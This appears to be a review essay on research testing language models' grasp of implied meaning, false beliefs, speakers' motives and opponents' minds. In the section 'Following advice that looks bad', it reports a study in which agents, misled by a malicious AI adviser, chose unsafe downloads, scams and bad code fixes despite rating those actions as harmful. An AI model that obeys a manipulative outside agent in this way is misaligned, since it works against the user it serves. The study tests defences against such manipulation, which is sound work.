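Multiple-choice questions list the right interpretation among a few wrong ones, but listeners in the party game Wavelength have to find it themselves. A speaker sees a number between 0 and 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and gives a short clue to help the listener guess the number. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used 50 pairs of opposites with two target numbers each. For a target of 70 on the scale from hot to cold, one person gave the clue "Early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76.3.

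The researchers tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, along with DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 (all 2024 or 2025). As listeners, the largest models came close to human accuracy. The best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with the average of 40 people's guesses, which is usually more accurate than one person's guess. The models' guesses varied less than people's, so they captured the typical interpretation better than the range of interpretations.

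Giving clues was harder. The speaker must anticipate how a listener will interpret a clue. The researchers tried to add this step using a version of the rational speech act model. A language model proposed 32 clues for each target number, and the method favoured clues likely to lead a simulated listener to that number. The table shows how far the average guess was from the target when Qwen3 32B (2025) gave the clues.

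| Source of the clue | People guessing | Qwen3 32B guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, direct answer | 15.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3, written reasoning | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3, direct answer and simulated listener | 11.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3, written reasoning and simulated listener | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| People | 9.0 | 9.9 |

The model gave considerably better clues with the simulated listener, which suggests that it hadn't fully considered the listener when it answered directly. For a target of 60 on a scale from short to long, its direct answer was "Jeans", and people's guesses averaged 84. With the simulated listener, it gave "Novella", and guesses averaged 49. Guesses averaged 59 for a person's clue, "Hollywood movie".

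Human and model clues rank differently in the two columns. When Qwen3 guessed, its own best clues beat the human ones by a clear margin, but people understood the human clues better. Anyone relying on Qwen3 as the judge would have concluded that it had overtaken people at giving clues. The human clues also had some advantage, because the researchers selected the best of several for each target.

Wavelength also records what the speaker intended, which most tests of speaker meaning do not. Jane is fictional and can't tell us why she changed the subject to coffee, so the right answer is whatever the test's writers had in mind. A test on satire, fiction or poetry would need an equally reliable record, such as a letter in which the poet explains a line. Otherwise it would measure agreement with other readers, who may have misunderstood the poet. If the work is famous, a model may have been trained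 on the letter, or on critics who quote it, and could repeat the explanation without being able to work it out from the poem.

### Telling a model about pragmatics

In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) summarised Grice's theory in the prompt and told the model to follow it when reasoning. They used five of the seven kinds of question from Hu and colleagues: polite lies, indirect requests, irony, flouted maxims and metaphor. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, phi-4 and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 (all 2024).

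Every model scored higher with the summary than with the two ordinary prompts, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The gain over the better ordinary prompt ranged from 3.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 9.6 for phi-4. Phi-4 matched the human score, and GPT-4o exceeded it. A summary of relevance theory, a later account of how people interpret utterances, also helped most models. For larger models, just naming the theory raised scores by about one to three points.

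Performance on irony improved most, though an expert on Grice might have expected the largest gains on flouted maxims. GPT-4o can hardly have learned to recognise irony from a few sentences of theory, so at least some of its earlier mistakes were probably failures to use an ability it already had.

The gains may also have arisen because a prompt about implied meanings makes a model more likely to reject literal readings in general. The literal reading is wrong in all five kinds of question, so this would raise the model's score here, but it would also lead the model to misread sincere speakers. A fairer test would include sincere remarks in the same words, such as the thanks to the neighbour who sat through the school concert. There is also less evidence than the figure of 520 questions implies. Hu and colleagues had presented each story with its answers in five different orders, so the questions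 probably use only about a hundred stories.

Hota and Jokinen (2025) found in *Implicature in Interaction* that people preferred replies from models that had been prompted to consider what a user was implying.

### White lies

A person who tells a white lie wants the listener to believe something false, usually to spare someone's feelings. To understand the lie, a reader has to recognise both the falsehood and the kind motive. Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TactfulToM* with 100 conversations. They collected and structured the lies, had GPT-4o turn them into dialogue, and had people check the results. Some characters know the truth and the reason for the lie, others know only the truth, and the person being lied to hears only the lie.

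The models were GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B (all 2024), and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a March version of DeepSeek-V3 (all 2025). The best, DeepSeek-V3, both recognised the falsehood and chose the right motive less than half the time. People scored over 85% on every type of question, but that result comes from twelve participants and 15 sets of questions. It also covers each type separately, so their score for getting both right would be somewhat lower.

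The conversations also differ in how much they reveal. Suppose someone turns down an invitation by claiming to have a restaurant reservation. The conversation may state that there is no reservation, or only that the speaker hasn't decided what to do that evening, or neither. The table gives two models' scores on multiple-choice questions.

| What the conversation reveals | GPT-4o: falsehood | GPT-4o: motive | DeepSeek-V3: falsehood | DeepSeek-V3: motive |
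|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that contradicts the lie | 79% | 56% | 79% | 88% |
| A fact that does not directly contradict it | 70% | 59% | 52% | 67% |
| No such fact | 61% | 43% | 35% | 65% |

Judging by the percentages, the rows rest on only 34, 27 and 23 conversations, so small differences mean little. But both models became worse at recognising the lie as the evidence became less direct. Oddly, in the last row, DeepSeek-V3 often chose a kind motive for a lie that it had failed to recognise as one. It may have picked the most plausible option without connecting it to the rest of the conversation.

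When the models had to explain the motive in their own words, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 75% to between 26% and 36%, depending on the scoring method. The researchers automatically matched each answer to the nearest multiple-choice option, which may have penalised good explanations in unexpected wording. They didn't report how people did on the same task, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

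Reasoning models had no consistent advantage. DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3 on most types of question, while OpenAI's reasoning models did worse than GPT-4o. All these models are at least a year and a half old, so their scores are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

### Fixed associations and how to rule them out

Grice asked why listeners expect speakers to follow the maxims. One answer, which he thought dull but adequate, is that people learn the habit in childhood, though he hoped to show that following the maxims is also rational. A language model might also learn common implicatures as habits of the language. "Some" usually suggests "not all", and in stories someone often closes a window after a character says that it is cold. A model could learn both patterns without inferring what any speaker knows or wants.

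Ruis and colleagues separated implicatures of this sort from ones that depend on the occasion. If someone asks "You know all these people?" and hears "Some", the answer means no in almost any setting. If someone invites a guest to stay for a nightcap and hears "I've gotta get up early", they have to infer that a person who gets up early may not want to stay out late drinking. GPT-4 did considerably better on the 47 exchanges of the first kind than on the 94 of the second, and most of its lead over Cohere's model came from the first. We would expect this gap if fixed associations contributed to GPT-4's score, but it doesn't prove that they did, because people also found the second kind harder.

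As a more direct check, Hu and colleagues removed the story and left only the remark and the question. The models' accuracy fell most for irony, followed by polite lies and flouted maxims, and much less for indirect requests and metaphors. People showed a similar pattern, so they too can interpret many stock requests without the context. The researchers also shuffled the words of the stories, though they tested only models on these versions. The best models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor, so they had probably been relying on individual words, such as those for emotions, more than on who did what to whom.

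Among the white lies, models did especially well on those about things like Santa Claus, where anyone who knows the custom can recognise the lie and its purpose without following the conversation. They had more trouble with lies that made sense only in the particular situation.

The Wavelength researchers take a middle position, that models can learn much of pragmatics from text but still benefit from explicit reasoning in many cases. Their results support this for giving clues, but the simulated listener did not significantly improve how well models understood clues, perhaps because the models already made such inferences or because their guesses were too concentrated for the method to change much.

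A test can rule out a fixed association between a word and an inference by keeping the words the same and changing only what the speaker knows. Suppose Ruth has four envelopes and says "Some of them contain cheques." If she has opened all four, she probably means that at least one has no cheque. If she has opened only two and found a cheque in each, "some" is the strongest claim she can safely make, and it suggests nothing about the other two. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) derived a prediction of this kind from the rational speech act model, and people's interpretations fitted it well in two experiments. A language model that had only learned to associate "some" with "not all" would draw the same conclusion in both cases.

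The three versions of the faux pas stories resemble this design, though they changed the remark to suggest what the speaker knew.

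## Tests of reading the person who wrote the message

Jill, Lisa and Ruth are fictional characters, so a model doesn't harm them by misjudging what they meant. A person who writes to a chatbot wants something, may hold mistaken beliefs, and may be repeating claims from someone selling a product.

### One wish in different words

A traveller in a hurry might ask for a faster way to Terminal B, complain that the terminal is far away and ask for a short cut, or ask how to get to the gate for flight 718. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, argue that a model which understands the traveller should respond in the same way to all of these. They write τ(*p*) for the intent behind a prompt *p*, and π(· | *p*) for the probabilities of the model's possible responses to it. A model understands what users intend if the following holds for any two prompts:

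$$\text{if } \tau(p_1) = \tau(p_2), \text{ then } \pi(\cdot \mid p_1) = \pi(\cdot \mid p_2)$$

$$\text{if } \tau(p_1) \neq \tau(p_2), \text{ then } \pi(\cdot \mid p_1) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid p_2)$$

In its strict form, the test requires prompts with the same intent to produce the same distribution of responses, and prompts with different intents to produce different distributions. This is impractical, since a model would fail for writing "3" after one prompt and "three" after another with the same intent. Kunievsky and Evans therefore offer a looser version that allows small differences and lets an evaluator decide which prompts share an intent and which responses are equivalent.

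To measure how close a model comes, they ask it for numerical estimates and divide the variance of its answers into a share from differences in intent, a share from differences in phrasing when the intent is the same, and a residual from differences between answers to the same prompt. As an invented example, suppose one user needs pizza for 20 guests and another for 40, and each might phrase the request in two ways. Each row has two answers, and the model gives each of them half the time.

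| Guests | Phrasing | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | "How many pizzas do I need?" | 3 or 11 | 7 |
| 20 | "What's a sensible pizza order?" | 9 or 17 | 13 |
| 40 | "How many pizzas do I need?" | 13 or 21 | 17 |
| 40 | "What's a sensible pizza order?" | 19 or 27 | 23 |

The model recommends an average of 10 pizzas for 20 guests and 20 pizzas for 40 guests. Both figures are 5 away from the overall average of 15, so intent contributes 5² = 25 to the variance. The average for each phrasing is 3 away from the average for that number of guests, so phrasing contributes 3² = 9. Single answers are 4 away from the average for their prompt, so the residual contributes 4² = 16. The total variance is 25 + 9 + 16 = 50, of which intent accounts for 50%, phrasing for 18% and the residual for 32%.

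Kunievsky and Evans used GPT-4.1 (2025) to write estimation questions about transport, personal finance, health, logistics and social planning. Each question had twelve versions with different quantities, and each version counted as a different intent. To vary the phrasing, they translated each question through a series of other languages and back into English, then had people check that the meaning was largely unchanged. Five models gave nearly 1.8 million answers in all.

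Intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in the two smallest models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B (both 2024), where most of the variance was residual. It accounted for about 50% in Llama 3.3 70B (2024) and the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 (2025). The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing, particularly in questions about social planning. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma did about as well as a Llama model nearly six times as large, so size alone did not determine performance.

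A high share for intent shows that a model's answers depend on what the user asked for, but the answers may still be wrong. If the model in the pizza example mixed up the two parties and recommended about 20 pizzas for 20 guests and 10 for 40, all three shares would stay the same. Kunievsky and Evans accept that consistency differs from correctness. They point out that a model trained only on economic data from 2020 may understand a question about 2023 and consistently give an outdated answer. The measure can't distinguish that model from one that consistently misreads the question.

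The experiment also required little inference about anyone's mind, because the user typed the quantity that distinguished one intent from another. The definition assigns exactly one intent to each prompt, so it cannot represent an ambiguous message such as "Nice of you to turn up". It also uses "intent" in an unusual sense. Someone who asks whether a fair coin will land heads has the same intent as someone who asks whether a random number between −1 and 1 is positive, if both should get "1" half the time and "0" otherwise.

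The test is more useful for finding models whose estimates change with phrasing. People phrase requests differently depending on their dialect and education, so such a model may serve some groups worse than others. An ordinary accuracy test with one wording per question would miss this.

### Users who believe something false

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested whether models keep track of what a user believes when the belief is false. Their benchmark, KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), contains 13,000 questions of 13 kinds. One kind has the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" The right answer is yes, even if *p* is false.

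James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, and then asks what fraction he believes we use, he gets a request for more context and an explanation that the idea is a myth, instead of the answer "10%".

The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. GPT-4o (2024) acknowledged 98.2% of users' true beliefs but only 64.4% of their false ones. DeepSeek R1 (2025) acknowledged over 90% of the true beliefs and 14.4% of the false ones. Models released since GPT-4o acknowledged 95% of false beliefs attributed to someone else, as in "Mary believes that *p*", but only 62.6% of the user's own.

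Since these models nearly always recognised Mary's false belief, they seem able to separate a belief from the facts, but they may misjudge what the user is asking. People rarely say what they believe and then ask whether they believe it. A listener who follows Grice in assuming that the question has a point might take it to mean "Am I right?" In that case, "no" is a helpful correction and doesn't show that the listener missed the belief.

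Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found evidence for this explanation. They tested ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 (2024), Gemma 3 (2025) and Qwen 3.5 (2026) families on 1,000 statements, half of them false, and replaced "believe" with other expressions. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, about 43% of responses mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these responses were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. They then added instructions about fact-checking. The table shows how often the models correctly confirmed the user's attitude to a false claim.

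| The user's words | No instruction | Must check facts | May check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

A single instruction removed much of the problem, so Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models had the ability but confused one task with another. But the right answer was always yes, so an instruction that made the models more agreeable would also have raised their scores. A fairer test would include questions such as "I believe that *p*. Do I doubt that *p*?", and Nguyen and Salim suggest something similar for future work. They did rule out agreeableness in a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. When they reduced the model's attention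 to the claim while it answered, the share of false beliefs it confirmed rose from 59% to 71%, but its accuracy in judging the claims themselves false hardly changed, going from 83% to 80%.

The verb matters too. Without an instruction, accuracy was 50 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones with "vaguely remember", and 28 points lower with "believe". Someone with a vague memory may want the facts checked. "Remember" also normally implies that the memory is true, so denying that a user remembers a falsehood is partly defensible. But the gap was almost as large, 49 points, with "am certain", and a user who is certain is less likely to be asking for a check.

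Whether a model should correct the user depends on what the user is doing. Nguyen and Salim mention note-taking and emotional support, where a correction may be unwelcome, but they warn that an instruction against fact-checking could suppress corrections that people need. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School recommends recognising the belief before checking it. A chatbot can do both in one reply, by telling Zou that he believes the figure is 10% and that the figure is a myth. The multiple-choice format doesn't allow such a reply, so a low score mainly shows which task a model performs by default.

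### Advice from people with something to gain

People who receive advice consider whether the speaker knows the subject and why the speaker is giving the advice. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) breaks the second question down into the speaker's intentions and incentives. A friend who earns a commission may still want what is best for the listener, and a stranger with nothing to gain may not care. The corresponding mathematical model gives the speaker a level of benevolence, λ, between 0 and 1. If an action *a* is worth *R*ₗ to the listener and *R*ₛ to the speaker, the speaker values it at

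$$R(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1 - \lambda) R_S(a)$$

Suppose a saver is choosing between two funds. Fund A is worth 10 to the saver and nothing to the adviser. Fund B is worth 4 to the saver and pays the adviser a commission worth 10. An adviser with λ = 0.9 gives the saver's gain a weight of 0.9 and their own a weight of 0.1. This adviser values A at 9 and B at 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6, and so will tend to recommend A. An adviser with λ = 0.2 values A at 2 and B at 8.8, and so will tend to recommend B. The saver doesn't know how good the funds are and has to infer it from the recommendation. Praise for B is better evidence of its quality if the adviser is benevolent or the commission is small.

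Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, used this mathematical model as a standard. In short scenarios about finance, property and medicine, a speaker recommended an option. The speakers differed in how close they were to the listener and in what they stood to earn. Language models rated their trust in the speaker, the speaker's incentive and the quality of the option. The quality ratings of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B (all 2024) correlated with people's at above 0.9. They also correlated at 0.79 to 0.91 with the mathematical model's predictions from each language model's own ratings of trust and incentive.

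Three reasoning models, o1 (2024), o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 (both 2025), were less consistent, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.72 on that second comparison. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the advice itself but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it. The researchers limited these models to 750 tokens per answer, which may have cut some of their reasoning short.

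Reasoning also had a surprising effect in a guessing game that Wu and colleagues gave to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model could revise its guess after receiving another player's advice or secretly seeing that player's answer. Like people, both models gave less weight to the advice, which might have been meant to mislead them. When they reasoned step by step, however, they usually moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number, whereas people moved about a third of the way.

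Wu and colleagues then tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B on 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The models rated the channel's trustworthiness, the benefit of the deal to the channel, and the product. Correlations with the mathematical model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations only to between 0.03 and 0.31. The models did worse with long transcripts than with short ones, perhaps because the extra material distracted them.

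Part of the drop may come from the method. In the short scenarios, each model rated all the speakers in one conversation and could compare them, and the researchers repeated the procedure many times. For the sponsorships, they asked for each rating once, in a separate conversation. Every sponsorship message was also a paid advertisement, so the motives probably varied less than those of strangers and close friends, which tends to lower a correlation. The researchers report no human ratings of the same messages, so we don't know how consistently people would judge them.

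### Following advice that looks bad

Models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and may act on advice from strangers. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2026: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The agents had to find a safe download among websites that spread viruses, choose the best of several online listings while avoiding scams, or select code that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 (2025), acting as an outside adviser, had the right answer and instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it.

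The agents solved about 71% of the tasks without advice and 91% with good advice. Malicious advice lowered their success rate by about 41 percentage points on average. The test had only 24 tasks, four of them with websites, so the results for individual models are imprecise. But all six models did considerably worse on average with the malicious adviser.

The researchers also asked the models to rate the suggested actions from −1 (defeats the purpose of the task) to 1 (the best possible action). The average was −0.47 for malicious suggestions and 0.54 for helpful ones. The models could therefore often recognise harmful suggestions when asked to rate them, although they tended to follow such suggestions when not asked to rate them. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to naive trust, which may come from training that rewards models for satisfying users.

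These ratings concern the action, not the adviser's motive. An incompetent adviser would also suggest bad actions, and a model could give such a suggestion a low rating without suspecting bad intentions. The motive makes little difference to the agent's immediate decision. It matters more when the adviser sends further messages, because an incompetent adviser may be right next time, while a saboteur will keep trying to mislead.

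Two changes made the agents more careful. Warning them that the advice might be manipulative raised success with the malicious adviser by 18 points. The other change was a program that had the model evaluate each suggested action without seeing the adviser's wording and kept a running estimate of how useful the adviser was. It raised success with the malicious adviser by 36 points. With the helpful adviser, the warning reduced success by 16 points and the program reduced it by 17, because the agents now ignored some good advice.

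Robinson and colleagues also cite work by Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, who attribute models' failure to challenge harmful beliefs to a lack of vigilance. In KaBLE, by contrast, models often corrected the user when they should only have reported the user's belief. A general tendency to agree or disagree with users can't explain both results, and the form of the request probably explains much of the difference.

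### Malice and virtue

Judging people's motives too kindly could also make a model easy to mislead. Wu and Shi studied this in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), using a story about a doctor, Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Bauer then either stays silent, reports the colleague within the clinic, goes to the authorities or tells the press. In this test the model judges a character rather than the person writing to it, but a chatbot needs the same kind of judgement when a user describes a dispute at work.

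The researchers compared models' ratings of Bauer's motives with those of two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742. When Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma 4 12B (2026) rated his concern for others about one point higher than people did on a six-point scale. It rated his wish to harm or embarrass the colleague 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did, whatever he had done. When he reported the fraud, nine other models also rated his concern for others higher and his wish to harm or embarrass the colleague lower than people did. Four were Claude models from 2026 (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1), and five were models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

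When Bauer stayed silent, Gemma rated his sense of duty and concern for others lower than people did. It seems to make a sharper moral distinction than people do between someone who reports fraud and someone who doesn't.

In a similar story about an insurance company, 201 people had explained in their own words why an employee acted as they did. Depending on what the employee had done, between 8.5% and 16.3% of the answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Gemma mentioned such a wish in at most 1% of its answers. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%, while an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair had little effect. Gemma could therefore attribute malice when the story supplied a reason for it, but rarely did so otherwise. Measurements of its internal activity also showed no sign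 of an unstated suspicion of malice when it rated Bauer.

The ratings count against the claim that these models match human judgements of motive, and they matter to anyone who uses a model in place of human participants or to help resolve complaints. They don't show that the models were wrong about Bauer. He is fictional, the story doesn't establish why he acted, and people may be too cynical about whistleblowers.

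### Misread requests in real conversations

Experiments use messages that researchers wrote or selected, while logs of ordinary use record what people chose to type and what they did when the reply was wrong. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed English conversations from WildChat and Bing Chat, in which people used OpenAI's models, and compared them with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant. The researchers checked a sample of GPT-4o-mini's labels against their own, then used the model to label the turns. The table shows the share of each party's turns that received each label.

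| What happens | A model assists | A person assists |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks for or offers clarification | 2% | 2% |
| The user asks for or offers clarification | 6% | 3% |
| The user corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| The user rewords a request | 5% | 4% |
| The assistant gives much more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that models were three times less likely to initiate clarification than the humans using them. But people who played the assistant clarified just as rarely as the models, so the low rate alone isn't evidence that models interpret requests worse than people would.

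Users' corrections are better evidence of misreading. Users corrected models six times as often as they corrected human assistants, which suggests that the human assistants had less need to ask. Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences between the collections make direct comparison difficult. MultiWOZ was a crowdsourced collection built around particular tasks, and people may bring vaguer or more varied requests to a chatbot.

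One misunderstanding also tended to follow another. In WildChat, the probability that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding rose from 12% to 30% if their previous turn had. An early misreading might lead to later ones, but some requests may also have been hard to understand from the start. Among people who used WildChat more than once, 10.7% of sessions began with the user repeating or correcting a request from the previous half hour.

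Shaikh and colleagues tested whether models ask when they should, using RIFTS, a set of 1,740 opening requests they selected from WildChat. They trained a model to predict from the opening request whether the user would later need to correct, clarify or add something. The requests that need clarification include "I need to remove a heart", which could concern a drawing, an app or a patient. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, responded as the benchmark required only 23% of the time on average, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed, but took the required initiative in only about 2% of the other cases.

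This is strong evidence that those models almost always answered straight away, but weaker evidence that they misunderstood. RIFTS also requires a clarifying question after "What causes tailbone pain?", where a list of common causes might be all the user needs. Llama 3.1 8B's (2024) score rose to 54% when the researchers' prediction model told it when to ask. Llama could ask a question when told to, but the prediction model had identified which users needed one.

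A clarifying question is also a poor way for users to judge whether an assistant has understood them. *Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that such questions may make users feel understood whether or not the information the assistant then provides is correct. Someone who asks for help with a CV and gets the question "What kind of job is it for?" may feel understood before the chatbot has used the answer. Researchers who count corrections in logs also miss users who give up or never notice that the reply answered a different question.

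## Tasks in which the model must act on what others think

Many jobs people give to language models, such as teaching or negotiating, require the model to adjust what it does to what someone else knows and wants, so some researchers now test that directly. Robinson and colleagues' agents often followed advice that they could recognise as harmful, a weakness that a test made up only of questions would miss.

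### Predicting a player and playing against one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish two abilities. Literal theory of mind is predicting what another agent will do, and functional theory of mind is adapting one's own actions to that agent. They measure the first by prediction error, which in their games is the share of the other player's moves that the model gets wrong. They measure the second by regret, which is how much less the model earns than the best possible play against the same opponent:

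$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r^*_t - r_t)$$

Here *r*ₜ is what the model earns in round *t*, *r*\*ₜ is what the best play would earn, and *T* is the number of rounds.

In the simplest game, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best strategy is to always play paper. A player who chooses at random averages 0 points per round and so has a regret of 1 per round.

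Llama 2 70B Chat (2023) predicted the opponent's move correctly 92.1% of the time, yet its regret was 0.857 per round, not much better than random play. If it had always played the move that beats its own prediction, its regret would have been only about 0.119. Its prediction was wrong in 7.9% of rounds, and acting on a wrong prediction leads either to a tie, which scores 1 point less than a win, or to a loss, which scores 2 points less. If both are equally common, the average regret per round is 0.079 × 1.5 ≈ 0.119.

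In early experiments, Riemer and colleagues found that common open models chose the three moves about equally often. In game theory, this is the recommended strategy against an opponent who might exploit any habit, but it gives up a point per round against an opponent who never changes moves.

The accurate predictions are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, because the prompt contained a long record of the opponent making the same move, and a program trained to continue text can repeat a word without any notion of a player. At all three sizes of Llama 2, the base model predicted slightly better than the chat version. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct (2023) was right 96.7% of the time when the researchers took its prediction directly from its word probabilities, but only 33.5% of the time when it reasoned in writing first, which is no better than guessing.

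A model can also play poorly for reasons other than misjudging its opponent. In one version of the game, Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B Instruct (2024) what the opponent was about to play. Its regret was still 0.238, compared with 0.083 for a small program that started with no knowledge of the game and kept a table of which moves had worked. Llama didn't have to predict the opponent's move, so it must have had trouble with something else. They suspect the length of the prompt.

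A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 (2025) showed the opposite pattern. Its regret was only 0.074, although it predicted just 63.7% of the opponent's moves and would have done much worse by following its predictions. But its regret rose to 0.906 against an opponent that reacted to earlier moves.

### Mouldy crisps

The same gap appears in stories. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models and had three people check each one. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps. Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer three questions: whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Someone who realises that Mary can't see into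 the can should find all three easy.

The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the 21 models tested, including some that the researchers added later. Guessing would produce 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Next action | Judgement of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
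| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The models' own knowledge seems to have affected what they expected of the character. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, because the toolbox contained a snake.

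The awareness scores probably overstate the models' ability. The main character is unaware of the problem in every story, so a model that always answers no would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B (2024), a very small model, scored 91.8% on awareness, 22.1% on actions and 49.3% on judgements. The judgement question can also be read another way, since buying mouldy crisps is in one sense a bad idea whether or not Mary knows about the mould. That could explain why some models did far worse than chance on this question, but not their mistakes about what she would do.

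Gu and colleagues then reminded three models of their own answers about awareness before asking the other questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on actions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgements. GPT-4o's rose to 82.8% on actions and 42.2% on judgements. The reminder added no facts about the story, although it hinted that awareness mattered. It helped more than a general instruction to think step by step, which brought GPT-4o to only 62.8% and 39.2%. These models could often use what they had inferred about a character, but didn't reliably do so without a reminder. Finding out whether they had represented the character's ignorance all along would require measuring their internal activity.

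### Opponents who model the player

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people in two games. The opponents tracked the player, unlike a fixed opponent, which has no beliefs about the player.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when the employer doesn't. The employer was a computer program based on how people had played in an earlier study. Sohail and colleagues fitted each group's choices with formulas for three levels of opponent modelling.

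At the lowest level, the player ignores the employer and repeats whatever has paid. After earning *R* from an action with an estimated value of *V*, the player moves the estimate part of the way towards *R*:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \eta\,(R - V)$$

The learning rate *η* controls the size of the step. At the next level, the player keeps an estimate *P* of the probability that the employer will not inspect, and updates it after each round:

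$$P_{\text{new}} = P + \eta\,(p - P)$$

Here *p* is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 otherwise. At the highest level, the player also considers what the employer expects:

$$P_{\text{new}} = P + \eta\,(p - P) + \kappa\,(q - Q)$$

*Q* is the player's guess at how likely the employer thought the player was to work, *q* is 1 if the player worked and 0 otherwise, and *κ* controls how much this matters.

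Suppose *η* is 0.3, *κ* is 0.1 and *P* is 0.5. The researchers' formula then gives a *Q* of 0.2. The employee works and the employer doesn't inspect. A player at the middle level raises *P* to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. A player at the highest level adds another 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and reaches 0.73, because the employer didn't expect the employee to work and will now be less inclined to inspect. If the employee had shirked instead, the highest-level player's *P* would have been 0.63.

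The highest level best fitted both people's choices and GPT-5's, although the prompt included no instruction to think about the employer. On a scale from 0 to 1, people earned 0.545 on average and GPT-5 earned 0.533, which is not a significant difference. The fit to GPT-5's choices was imperfect, however. Players simulated from the fitted formula switched between working and shirking in 42.6% of rounds, while GPT-5 switched in 53.1%.

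GPT-4.1 (2025) shirked in 95% of rounds and earned only 0.371. When the researchers asked it to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it earned 0.556, and the highest level now fitted its choices best. The same request helped Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) and the chat model DeepSeek offered in 2025. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, so those two can't have gained by predicting the employer's choices correctly. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so these models may have gained mainly by becoming harder to predict.

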